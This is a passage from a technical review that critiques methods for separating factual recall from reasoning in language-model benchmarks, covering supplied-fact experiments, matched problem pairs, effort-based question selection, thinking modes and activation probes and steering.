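| Ingredients from MMLU-Pro solutions | 82.49 | 81.50 | 74.46 | 74.12 |

The maths-trained models had stored no more of these facts than the base models. Yet the base models scored higher when the researchers gave them the maths-trained models' ingredients than when they used their own. On the science subjects in MMLU-Pro, Qwen's score rose from 59.03 to 63.66 per cent and Llama's from 47.73 to 53.91. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning training helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored. The base model could identify the relevant fact when asked about it directly, but did not retrieve it while solving the problem.

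The evidence is weaker on GPQA, where ingredients from the maths-trained models added 2.7 points for Qwen and 0.6 for Llama. Just reordering the ingredients changes these scores by 1 or 2 points.

The equal averages on the recall questions also do not rule out that the ingredients helped by supplying facts the model lacked. The base Qwen missed 28 per cent of the questions from GPQA solutions, and the ingredients behind those may be the ones that helped. A closer test would supply only the ingredients that the base model had recalled correctly. If the gain persisted, it could not come from missing facts.

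### Whether the choice of facts gives away the solution

The main objection to KRUX is that whoever picks the right facts has already done part of the reasoning. For the velmurin derivation, an ingredient might state the pharmacology formula for repeated doses. The formula is general, contains no numbers and does not mention velmurin, so it would pass a check for leaked answers. But supplying it reduces the problem to a single division, because the hard part was picking this formula out of everything the model knows about doses and decay.

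Some of the published ingredients have this fault. For a problem about cups and gallons, DeepSeek-R1's three ingredients together make up the solution: a gallon is 16 cups, doubling means multiplying by two, and converting to a larger unit means dividing.

Another ingredient comes close to naming an answer. The question asks which of four structures, one of them R-loops, is not involved in a gene therapy that uses a molecule called a Morpholino to make cells skip a faulty stretch of a gene. The ingredient, taken from Qwen's own solution, is the statement that using Morpholino to induce this skipping "does not involve R-loops". Li and colleagues report that no ingredient they inspected, including those from 300 solutions they checked blind, exposed a final answer, so their standard allows an ingredient to come very close to one.

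As a first control, they gave each base model the ingredients from its own solutions, reasoning that a leak would change the score. The scores barely changed. But a model's own ingredients can only leak its own answer, which it would probably have given anyway, so the control would miss such a leak. It also does not test whether DeepSeek-R1's ingredients leak better answers.

They also tried other extractors. Giving Qwen ingredients from DeepSeek-R1's solutions instead of its own raised its GPQA score by 13.0 points when DeepSeek-R1 extracted them, 11.7 when Gemini 3 Flash did, and 8.5 when a Qwen3 model did. The result therefore does not depend on one extractor. But all three worked from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the ingredients still reflect which facts DeepSeek-R1 used.

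In the most relevant control, Li and colleagues mixed each question's ingredients with those of five other questions in the same subject, in random order. They ran it on MMLU-Pro with eight models, four of which appear here.

| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro (%) | Own ingredients | DeepSeek-R1's ingredients | The same, mixed with neighbours' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | 59.0 | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| Qwen, maths-trained | 66.9 | 74.0 | 71.6 |
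| Llama, base | 47.7 | 60.5 | 58.1 |
| Llama, maths-trained | 59.7 | 69.0 | 63.3 |

For the trained models, the first column may show scores without any ingredients, because on GPQA the paper gives identical figures for both conditions.

Li and colleagues conclude that the ingredients carry general knowledge, because all eight models still gained when unrelated ingredients were added. They argue that if the ingredients were steps towards one particular answer, adding unrelated ones should have removed most of the gain. However, the gain shrank in every model, to between 38 and 92 per cent of its original size. More importantly, the right ingredients were still in the prompt, and a model could find them by matching their words to those in the question.

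Supplying the neighbours' ingredients alone would be more informative. If they raised the score, general knowledge of the subject would explain part of the gain; if they did not, the gain would depend on facts chosen for that question. Li and colleagues did not run this test, but they acknowledge that ingredients narrow the search for a solution and treat their gains as an upper bound on the benefit of recall.

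Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*, had four strong models list the facts needed to answer exam questions from MMLU. They then had Llama-3-8B retry questions it had answered incorrectly, with one of four additions to the prompt: a random fact as a control, facts the model had already used correctly, facts it had misapplied, or all the facts it had misapplied or left out. Among questions where the model had misapplied a fact, supplying all the misapplied and omitted facts brought accuracy to 66.2 per cent.

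Giving the model a random fact is a useful comparison because a second attempt will get some questions right by luck. But it does not show whether the right fact helps by supplying knowledge or by pointing to the solution, because a random fact differs from the right one in both respects. For a problem about water dripping from a cone, the published list of facts includes the chain rule, the link between radius and height, and the equation that joins them, which together amount to an outline of the solution.

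Such lists can also include facts a solver doesn't need. On a question about nuclear fission, Llama-3.1-8B used all seven listed facts and answered incorrectly, while a reasoning-trained model of the same size used three and answered correctly.

Another design supplies no facts, so nobody has to choose which ones would help the model. *IsoSci* (2026) contains 144 pairs of problems from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. The two problems in a pair have the same reasoning structure but need different knowledge, so a difference in accuracy should come from knowledge. For example, the velmurin derivation could be paired with a question about a drug building up in a patient's blood. The problems in a pair must be closely matched, because harder arithmetic or a more familiar form in one of them would also affect the difference.

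### Stronger models and research problems

KRUX gives no direct evidence about leading models or about questions on the contents of papers. Li and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and removed the LabBench tasks that require finding information in papers.

The closest repetition on strong models is in SciCode-Verified, whose problems come from published research. Hu and colleagues ran five models on the corrected benchmark with and without the scientists' background text. The last column is calculated the same way as for Qwen on GPQA.

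| Steps solved (%) | Without background | With background | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6 | 95.1 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.5 | 97.2 | 86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.9 | 92.3 | 57 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 68.1 | 90.2 | 69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 62.8 | 83.7 | 56 |

The background removed more than half of each model's errors, compared with 18 per cent for Qwen on GPQA. Strong models may be better at using what they are given, but the scientists also wrote the background for each specific problem, and it contains much more than general facts.

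Hu and colleagues examined 31 steps that at least two of the three strongest models failed without the background and passed with it. They found four recurring causes, only one of which was a missing fact in the ordinary sense. In that case, the models used the wrong momentum for light scattered straight back from a material, which should be twice the photon's own. In another problem, about nanoparticles held by light, the background gave a step-by-step derivation. Without it, the three models produced three inconsistent equations.

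The third cause of failure was that the models ignored the problem as stated. One problem specified an unusual form of an equation, and all three models replaced it with the textbook version. The background helped by repeating information they already had at the point where they needed it. The fourth cause was small coding errors, such as halving a time step twice, even though the models knew the method.

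*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026), a benchmark of data analysis for science, labelled the errors of models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and concluded that models fail because they misapply knowledge rather than lack it. These labels depend on someone's judgement of why an answer is wrong. Supplying the fact a question needs and retesting the model is a stronger test, provided the supplied text contains only that fact.

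Two further studies gave models reference information instead of selected facts. In *Knowledge before Reasoning* (2026), five strong models assigned enzymes to the categories of a standard four-level classification. All five did badly closed-book. When they were given the reference information, their accuracy at the most detailed level differed by less than 6 points within almost every setting. Scores can converge like this because the models differed only in knowledge, or because the task needs little reasoning once the material is supplied.

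*ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts from Wikipedia, gave models the page that held the answer. Every model gained far more from the page than from thinking before it answered. Gemma 4 31B trailed GPT-5.4 mini closed-book but overtook it with the page, so the closed-book ranking mostly reflected what each model remembered. With the page, the strongest models did almost as well on complex questions as on simple ones, but smaller models still struggled to combine facts from the page.

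In all these tests, someone who knew the answer, or where to find it, chose the material. Letting the model search for its own facts avoids this. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (2026) describes a research question about what a family of geometric surfaces becomes at its limits. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a confident but wrong answer from memory. With a tool for searching theorems from papers, it found relevant results in four papers and answered correctly. This is a single example, and the theorems it found may have come close to stating the answer. But the model had to decide which facts mattered, whereas KRUX supplies the relevant facts.

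## Labelling questions and switching reasoning on and off

An experimenter can also leave the questions as they are, without supplying facts, sort them into those that test knowledge and those that test reasoning, and compare a model's scores on the two groups. Another option is to run the model with thinking mode off and then on, or with more thinking, and count the extra correct answers. Testers often credit these to reasoning because the model's weights, and the knowledge stored in them, stay the same.

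### Sorting questions with a classifier

In *Reasoning or Knowledge*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions in 11 biomedical benchmarks by whether they test reasoning or knowledge. Most of the questions come from medical exams, but those in PubMedQA come from papers. One benchmark, MedXpertQA, has expert labels for this distinction. The researchers trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, to predict these labels, then used it to label all 11 benchmarks. It classed 32.8 per cent of the questions as needing multi-step reasoning, and models did worse on those. For example, HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, scored 44.8 per cent on them and 56.9 per cent on the knowledge questions.

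The 2025 preprint of *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* shows that the labels are noisy. On 100 test questions, half of each type, the classifier matched the original labels 81 times. A medical expert labelling the same questions matched them 79 times, so specialists also disagree about which questions need reasoning. A program using only the number of words in each question matched 72.

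Exam questions that need reasoning often describe a patient in detail, so length is a useful clue, but it can mislead. One long question lists a woman's symptoms and blood results and asks which test screens for kidney damage. The classifier labelled it as reasoning, but the expert labelled it as knowledge, presumably because the standard test does not depend on most of those details. A two-line question asks which clotting factor is missing in a boy who bleeds into his joints and whose uncles have the same problem. The expert labelled this one as reasoning, while the classifier labelled it as knowledge.

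These errors make the 32.8 per cent figure uncertain. The expert also checked 100 questions from the other benchmarks, 50 with each label, and agreed with 85 of the labels. If the 15 disagreements were split evenly between the two labels, the expert would class about 38 per cent of all questions as reasoning. The share would be 23 per cent if all 15 were questions labelled as reasoning, and 53 per cent if none were. *MediQAl* (2025), a set of French medical questions with similar automatic labels, reports an error rate of 8.4 per cent in a sample of 858. That check may have been more lenient, because the reviewers counted only labels that were explicitly wrong.

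A classifier trained on exam questions may also not suit questions about research. It labelled only 4.2 per cent of PubMedQA as reasoning, although that benchmark's main setting is "reasoning-required". PubMedQA's questions are paper titles, which look like short factual questions. The classifier also put 96 per cent of GPQA's biology and medicine questions in the knowledge group, while Li and colleagues include GPQA in a suite they chose for its demands on reasoning.

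The main result, that models do worse on reasoning questions, depends heavily on one benchmark, MedXpertQA, which is much harder than most of the others. DeepSeek-R1 got 36 per cent of MedXpertQA right, compared with 90 per cent of MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. MedXpertQA supplies 40 per cent of all the reasoning questions but only 9 per cent of the knowledge questions, so it lowers the reasoning average more than the knowledge average. The last two columns of the table leave it out and weight the other benchmarks by their number of questions.

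| Accuracy (%) | Knowledge, all | Reasoning, all | Knowledge, without MedXpertQA | Reasoning, without MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 79.1 | 83.6 |

Without MedXpertQA, the gap nearly disappears for Llama and reverses for the other two models. Within MedXpertQA, all three models score about the same on both types of question. The original gap therefore mostly reflects which benchmarks the questions came from, and it is weak evidence that these models reason worse than they remember.

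A training experiment in the preprint also casts doubt on the labels. If they separated two different skills, training on one type of question should mostly improve scores on that type. Thapa and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B further on 7,627 hard questions that the classifier had rated strongly as reasoning, and another copy on equally hard questions with lower ratings. The first copy scored 49.0 per cent on reasoning questions and 63.6 per cent on knowledge questions. The second scored 48.7 and 62.7 per cent, so the type of training question made little difference.

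Even a perfect label would describe the question, not how a particular model answers it. For example, a model that has seen a patient's case in training can answer a reasoning question from memory.

### Choosing questions by effort

Researchers can also sort questions by how models perform on them. Li and colleagues combined ten public science benchmarks into SciReas, a suite of 15,567 questions, most of which are exam or textbook problems, not questions about papers. They ran o3-mini and o4-mini on every question at low and high "reasoning effort", a setting that limits how many tokens a model can use for thinking before it answers. They kept the 1,260 questions that at least one of the two models missed at low effort and solved at high effort, and named this set SciReas-Pro.

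The idea is that a model has the same knowledge at both reasoning settings, so a question it solves only with more thinking must need complex reasoning. As intended, SciReas-Pro separates the settings better than SciReas. GPT-5 scored 3.01 points higher at high effort than at low effort on SciReas, and 12.22 points higher on SciReas-Pro. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap grew from 0.35 to 2.30 points.

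But this rule also selects questions that the model missed the first time and got right the second by chance. Suppose there are 10,000 questions, and on 400 of them more thinking turns a sure failure into a sure success. On another 2,000, the model is right half the time at either setting, and on the rest its result never changes. One run at each setting selects all 400 questions that need more thinking. It also selects about 500 of the 2,000, because the chance of a miss followed by a success is ½ × ½. More than half of the roughly 900 selected questions are therefore selected by chance.

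Rerunning the same model on the selected questions would reveal this. In the original runs, the model scored 0 per cent at low effort and 100 per cent at high effort by definition, because those results determined which questions were selected. In a second run, it would get half of the 500 lucky questions right at either setting, scoring 28 per cent at low effort and 72 per cent at high effort. A score well above zero at low effort is therefore a sign of lucky answers. With several runs at each setting, a tester could estimate a success rate for every question and keep only those on which more effort clearly helps. Li and colleagues do not report such a rerun.

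Li and colleagues ran the reasoning models at a temperature of 1, at which a model picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so their results could vary by chance. A temperature of 0 would not have removed the variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which tested models on agent tasks rather than questions about papers, found that scores still varied between runs at that setting. It attributes this to causes such as rounding and the way servers batch requests, and warns that a gain of 3 points in a single run could be noise. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that raising a model's reasoning effort did not reduce the variation between runs. Checking for this variation is easy with multiple-choice questions, because a program only has to compare letters, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) points out.

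GPT-5's wider gap between low and high reasoning effort on SciReas-Pro is good evidence that the set contains many questions on which more thinking helps several models. GPT-5 took no part in the selection, so lucky answers from o3-mini and o4-mini cannot have widened its gap. They would have narrowed it by adding questions on which effort makes no difference.

The checks that Li and colleagues did run are less convincing. They compared the questions that o3-mini solved only at high effort with those that other models solved only at high effort, and report agreement of between 72 and 94 per cent, depending on the benchmark. If this figure counts all questions, including the many that neither model selected, much of the agreement could be due to chance. Two models that each selected 8 per cent of the questions at random would agree on about 85 per cent.

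In another check, GPT-4.1 compared wrong answers given at low reasoning effort with right answers given at high effort, and attributed 91 per cent of the failures to poor reasoning. The researchers attributed 90 per cent of a sample of 80 to the same cause. But a judge sees only what the model wrote, and when a model guesses a fact it doesn't know, the resulting bad step can look like poor reasoning.

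The rule also excludes the hardest questions, because it keeps only questions that o3-mini or o4-mini solved at high effort. Li and colleagues built a second version with 3,208 questions that Qwen3-32B solved only with thinking switched on. At low effort, o3 scored 73.4 per cent on this version and 66.2 per cent on the whole of SciReas, so the selected questions were easier than average for a stronger model.

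SciReas-Pro also consists mostly of calculation questions. Of its 1,260 questions, 1,172 (93 per cent) contain numbers, compared with 64 per cent of the SciReas questions that the researchers sorted this way. A model could do well on SciReas-Pro and still be poor at, for example, judging whether a study supports its conclusion.

### Pairs of problems with the same steps

The matched pairs of problems in *IsoSci* can be used to test what thinking mode improves. The two problems in a pair must have the same solution steps once each required fact is replaced by its counterpart, and they must share no required facts. In one pair, the solver uses the ideal gas law to find the pressure of a gas in one problem and the weak-acid formula to find the acidity of a solution in the other. Both problems require recalling a formula, inserting the numbers and calculating.

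The researchers started from exam and textbook questions, not papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the partner problems, and three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, rated the pairs. Of 429 candidates, 217 passed, and the researchers kept 144.

*IsoSci* then compares a model in a reasoning configuration with one in a standard configuration. Two of the five comparisons switch thinking on and off in the same model, and the other three use different models. A gain is a problem that the reasoning configuration solves and the standard one does not. The researchers count the pairs with a gain on the first problem only (*k*_s), on the second only (*k*_t) and on both (*k*_b), and compute

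*p*_know = (*k*_s + *k*_t) / (*k*_s + *k*_t + *k*_b)

The argument is that better reasoning should help with both problems because both require the same steps, while better recall may help with only one.

| Reasoning and standard configuration | First only | Second only | Both | *p*_know (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, GPT-4o mini | 5 | 11 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on and off | 12 | 5 | 2 | 89.5 |
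| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking on and off | 7 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| QwQ-32B, Qwen2.5-72B | 11 | 3 | 4 | 77.8 |
| All five | 41 | 22 | 6 | 91.3 |

Of the 69 gains, 63 occurred on only one problem of the pair. The paper concludes that, on short science problems like these, thinking mainly helps models retrieve facts and does not improve the logical procedure.

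The ratio would be high even if the gains were pure chance. Suppose each problem flips from wrong to right with probability *g*, independently of its partner. A pair then has exactly one gain with probability 2*g*(1 − *g*) and two gains with probability *g*². The expected ratio is

*p*_know = 2*g*(1 − *g*) / (2*g*(1 − *g*) + *g*²) = 2(1 − *g*) / (2 − *g*)

When gains are rare, *g* is small and the expected ratio is close to 1. The five comparisons cover 5 × 144 = 720 pairs, 69 of which had a gain. This gives *g* ≈ 0.049 and an expected ratio of about 97 per cent. The observed ratio is lower, at 91.3 per cent. A high ratio is therefore no evidence that the gains come from knowledge.

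The ratio would also be high if thinking greatly improved reasoning. A model can gain on both problems in a pair only if it first failed both, and Gemini 2.0 Flash already solved 62 per cent of the problems with thinking off. If thinking let it solve all the others, and its original failures were independent of each other, 47 per cent of the pairs would have one gain and 14 per cent would have two. The ratio would be 77 per cent, which would wrongly suggest that most of the gains came from knowledge.

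The six pairs with gains on both problems, however, could mean that some improvements in reasoning do carry over between sciences. Chance would produce about 1.7 such pairs, and six or more only once or twice in 100 repetitions of the study. But the two problems in a pair may also be alike in difficulty or format, which would make them flip together. Four of the six pairs come from comparing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B, two different models. QwQ-32B, the reasoning model, gained 22 problems and lost about 10, so it had a real advantage that could carry over.

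Most of the other gains look like noise. When thinking was switched on, 21 of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers became right and 20 of its right answers became wrong. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the counts were 8 and 9. Counting only the gains attributes all 29 improvements to thinking, although the 29 losses suggest that about as many would have appeared if thinking had no effect. Running each configuration twice would show how many answers change by chance, but the study ran each problem only once per configuration.

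The models still reasoned with thinking switched off, because the prompt told them in both configurations to think step by step and show their working. In a manual check of 20 pairs of responses, final answers were of similar length with thinking on and off. The experiment therefore compares hidden thinking followed by a worked solution with a worked solution alone, so the small difference between them is weak evidence of how much working through a problem contributes.

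Some of the data are also unreliable. Across this and three other benchmarks, 23.1 per cent of model calls produced no valid answer, mostly because the model ran out of tokens. On the *IsoSci* problems, Qwen3-32B gave no valid answer to 88 of the 288 problems with thinking on and 86 with thinking off. When the researchers excluded such cases from their three main comparisons, the ratio was 94.4 per cent, close to the original 95.3. This suggests that the missing answers had little effect on the ratio, but both figures are also close to what would be expected by chance.

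The study probably also lost or misread many of o3-mini's answers. It reports that o3-mini scored only 60.0 per cent on science questions from MMLU, whereas Li and colleagues measured 82.1 per cent for o3-mini at low effort on the science subjects of the harder MMLU-Pro. In the study, o3-mini solved 16 problems that GPT-4o mini missed and missed 87 that GPT-4o mini solved. If many answers were lost or misread, these differences are weak evidence about reasoning.

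Some of the pairs do not fit the definition. One published example asks for the probability that a sample average falls in a given range, first for people's oxygen intake and then for the concentration of a salt solution. Both problems need the same theorem, so the knowledge they require overlaps completely. The answer key gives 0.6247 for the second problem, copied from the first. The correct answer is about 0.878, so a model that solves the problem will be marked wrong. Another example, on flow through a pipe, gives diameters in the first problem and areas in the second, which saves the solver a step.

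Matched pairs could still be informative if the results were counted differently. A tester could run each configuration several times, keep only the pairs in which the standard configuration usually fails both problems, and compare how often the thinking configuration solves one with how often it solves both. If solving one problem made solving the other much more likely than usual, and the two were no more alike in difficulty or format than other problems, the improvement would probably be in the steps they share.

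### Thinking about questions with nothing to work out

*IsoSci*'s claim that thinking helps models retrieve facts may still be right, because a better experiment supports a version of it. In a March 2026 paper, Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. The closed-book questions covered general trivia rather than papers, and most needed a single fact, such as who wrote a certain book. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which builds its questions from templates.

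Each model answered every question 100 times in each mode. The researchers used these answers to calculate pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If 2 of the 100 answers are correct, pass@1 is 2 per cent and pass@10 is about 19 per cent. The measure shows whether a model can find the correct answer at all, even if it usually gives a wrong one.

Thinking raised pass@*k* for all three models on both sets of questions, and weaker models had larger relative gains. The gap between thinking on and off often widened as *k* grew, and thinking nearly doubled the score in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Thinking gave the models access to facts that they almost never produced without it. If it had only made them more consistent in producing answers they were already likely to give, the gap should have closed with more attempts.

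SimpleQA-Verified marks which questions need reasoning or several steps, and 903 of the 1,000 need only one step. The relative gain from thinking was no larger on complex questions than on simple ones, though with so few complex questions the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the large gain on simple questions shows that a model can benefit from thinking even when there is nothing to derive.

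The researchers tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that producing more tokens lets the model do more computation before it answers, whatever the tokens contain. To test this, they replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. The table shows the accuracy of a single answer.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy (%) | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
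|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Thinking replaced by filler | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Thinking on | 27.9 | 56.9 |

The last row leaves out 25 questions from the first set and 39 from the second, so the comparison is approximate, but the filler clearly produced most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. To check whether the model simply works better in thinking mode because its training favoured that mode, the researchers tried the filler sentence once, and the longer filler did better. On SimpleQA-Verified, more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, after which scores fell. No amount of filler matched real thinking over the whole range of *k*.

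The second explanation, which the researchers call factual priming, is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. They extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as a list. With thinking off, the model did considerably better with this list than with filler of similar length. With thinking on, it did as well on EntityQuestions with the list alone as with full thinking. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without thinking. It answered correctly when given a list of facts from its own thinking, though the list did not identify the tenth king.

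These lists resemble the knowledge ingredients of Li and colleagues, but the model that answers the question also generates them, so it could already produce every fact they contain. This is therefore the clearer evidence that thinking helps a model use its stored knowledge.

Thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer. The researchers had a model with web search check the facts in each piece of thinking. When all the facts were correct, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly 41.4 per cent of the time, compared with 26.4 per cent when at least one was wrong. Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

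These results undermine any method that treats the gain from thinking as a measure of reasoning. SciReas-Pro keeps questions that a model solves only with more effort, on the assumption that the model can access the necessary knowledge at both settings. The knowledge is in the weights both times, but the model may need more thinking to recall it. Some of the 1,260 questions may therefore test recall of an obscure constant or definition. Similarly, if a model's score on a benchmark of papers rises from 40 to 55 per cent with thinking on, the model may be reasoning better about the papers or remembering more of them.

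A tester could use the velmurin derivation to separate knowledge from reasoning. Suppose thinking raises the chance that a model recalls the half-life from 60 to 75 per cent, and the chance that it then finishes the calculation from 70 to 84 per cent. The tester asks the question with and without the half-life supplied, each with thinking on and off.

| Derivation question | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain |
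|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life not stated | 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% | 0.75 × 0.84 = 63% | 21 points |
| Half-life stated | 70% | 84% | 14 points |

The 14-point gain in the second row is better evidence of reasoning than the 21-point gain in the first, because the model doesn't have to remember the half-life. If thinking had improved only recall of the half-life, the first row would still show a gain of 10.5 points, but the second would show none. Someone who ran only the first row would credit all 21 points to reasoning.

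Even those 14 points may include some recall, since thinking might help the model remember the pharmacology formula for repeated doses. Some of the gain could also come from extra computation. Replacing the thinking in the second row with filler would show how much of the gain depends on what the model writes, but this works only if testers can overwrite the model's thinking.

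## Evidence from inside the model

A model can give the 12-day figure for velmurin by copying it from the paper or by recalling it. If copying and recall leave different traces in the model's computation, a researcher who examines that computation may be able to tell which one produced the answer.

### Probes, steering and their controls

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. A linear probe is a classifier that uses these activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether a question needs reasoning. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and test the probe on others.

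A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can change the activations while the model is answering and see whether the answer changes. One way to do this, called steering, is to add a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the activations.

A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to whether the model is recalling or reasoning. If all the reasoning questions come from a maths test and all the recall questions from a quiz, the probe can tell them apart just by detecting digits. Four controls help to catch such cases.

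| Control | Procedure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Shuffle the labels and train the probe again | The probe still beats chance |
| Text-only classifier | Predict the labels from the length or words of the questions | It does nearly as well as the probe |
| Held-out question types | Train on some subjects or datasets and test on others | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Random directions | Steer with random vectors of the same size | They have the same effect |

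### One direction for reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, proposed that a single direction in a model's activations governs the balance between reasoning and recall. They computed it by subtracting one average from another:

*v* = mean(*h* on reasoning items) − mean(*h* on memory items)

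Here *h* is the activation vector of the question's last token at one layer. If the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), *v* would be (2, 0). To steer the model, they replaced *h* with *h* + *αv*. A positive *α* pushes the model towards the reasoning items and a negative one towards the memory items.

None of the questions came from papers. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each MMLU-Pro question needs, from 0 to 1, and questions above 0.5 went into the reasoning class. The researchers classified the other questions by dataset. GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and its multilingual version MGSM counted as reasoning. PopQA, a set of factual questions, and the humanities part of C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, counted as memory.

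The direction separated the two classes in all four families of open models tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Within MMLU-Pro, a question's position along the direction also rose with GPT-4o's rating, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for Llama-3-8B and 0.75 for Mistral-7B. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model gained from steering.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA | C-Eval | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MGSM |
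|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.8 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 5.6 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Steering never lowered accuracy, but the researchers chose the sign of *α* to suit each class of question and tuned its size on validation questions. Such tuning tends to find a setting that helps, whatever the vector represents. The gains average 7.8 points on the two halves of MMLU-Pro and 2.0 on the other datasets. These were base models, not trained to follow instructions, so steering may have helped partly by getting them to answer in the expected form. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a vector added at the last layer can force a response to open with a word such as "Step". Hong and colleagues' table compares steered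 models with unsteered ones, but a random vector tuned in the same way would be a better baseline.

They also steered Llama on 184 questions that it had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction contradicted GPT-4o's rating. Accuracy rose from 0 to 21 per cent. It could not have fallen, because every original answer was wrong, and picking a different option at random on a ten-option question would be right 11 per cent of the time.

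The most useful result for benchmark builders comes from testing models on GSM-Symbolic, which changes details such as the numbers in GSM8K problems. Steering models towards memory lowered scores more on these variants than on the originals, and a small amount of steering slightly raised scores on the originals. Hong and colleagues suggest that GSM8K had leaked into the models' training data and that the models partly relied on memory to solve it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a similar pattern for neurons linked to memorised answers. On leaked test sets, suppressing these neurons at the most sensitive layer cut accuracy by 3.8 per cent and amplifying them raised it by 4.4 per cent. Steering had no systematic effect on leak-free sets.

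### What else the direction might track

Besides requiring reasoning, maths problems contain numbers and tend to be longer than trivia questions. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) measured how much such differences matter in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. In a first comparison of maths problems with PopQA questions, length alone identified the class about 96.5 per cent of the time. Nabi then matched 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions for length.

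| Classifier | Accuracy on the 400 matched questions (%) |
|---|---|
| Length of the question | 64.75 |
| Words in the question | 96.00 |
| Direction in the activations | 99.75 |
| Probe trained on random labels | 48.75 |

The results with random labels show that the separation was not an artifact of the probe. But the direction in the activations classified 399 questions correctly, only 15 more than the 384 classified correctly from the words alone. The direction may separate reasoning from recall, or it may separate mathematical text from factual text.

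Nabi also computed the direction in a version of the model trained further on maths problems with reinforcement learning. The cosine similarity of the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated, averaged 0.45 across layers. The new direction separated the questions just as well. A tester therefore has to recompute the direction for each version of a model.

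The same confusion between a skill and its dataset affects attempts to distinguish kinds of reasoning. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) took deductive, inductive and abductive questions from three benchmarks (abduction means choosing the most likely explanation). A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning every time. After the researchers removed everything in the activations that they could predict from the source benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, which is chance level.

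They conclude that the probe detected only format. But each type of reasoning came from one benchmark, so removing the source also removed any trace of the reasoning type. This common design cannot distinguish reasoning type from source, so the result does not show that the model lacks a separate representation of reasoning. Their steering test does not have this problem. Steering from one type towards another scored 40.0 per cent on their accuracy measure, compared with an average of 31.7 per cent for 20 random directions. Five of the 20 did at least as well (p = 0.286), so the apparent advantage could easily be chance.

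*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) applied Hong and colleagues' method to questions about the meaning of idioms. Average gains were between 0.36 and 0.78 points, and steering towards memory often helped slightly more than steering towards reasoning. The study concludes that memory and reasoning are "not cleanly separable". However, it reports the best of 15 or more layers for each language and task, and choosing the best of that many would usually produce a small gain even with a useless vector. That would also explain why steering in opposite directions seemed to help.

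Reasoning and recall may not even be opposite ends of a single scale. Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking improves the recall of simple facts, so a model can do more of both at once.

A fairer test would draw both classes from the same source. For the velmurin paper, one question could be how many days pass until half of the compound is left, and another how many pass until a quarter is left. The questions share a topic, a length and a type of answer, but the second needs an extra step if the paper gives only the half-life. A probe trained on such pairs from chemistry and tested on pairs from medicine could not succeed by recognising which dataset a question came from.

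### Detecting whether an answer came from the text

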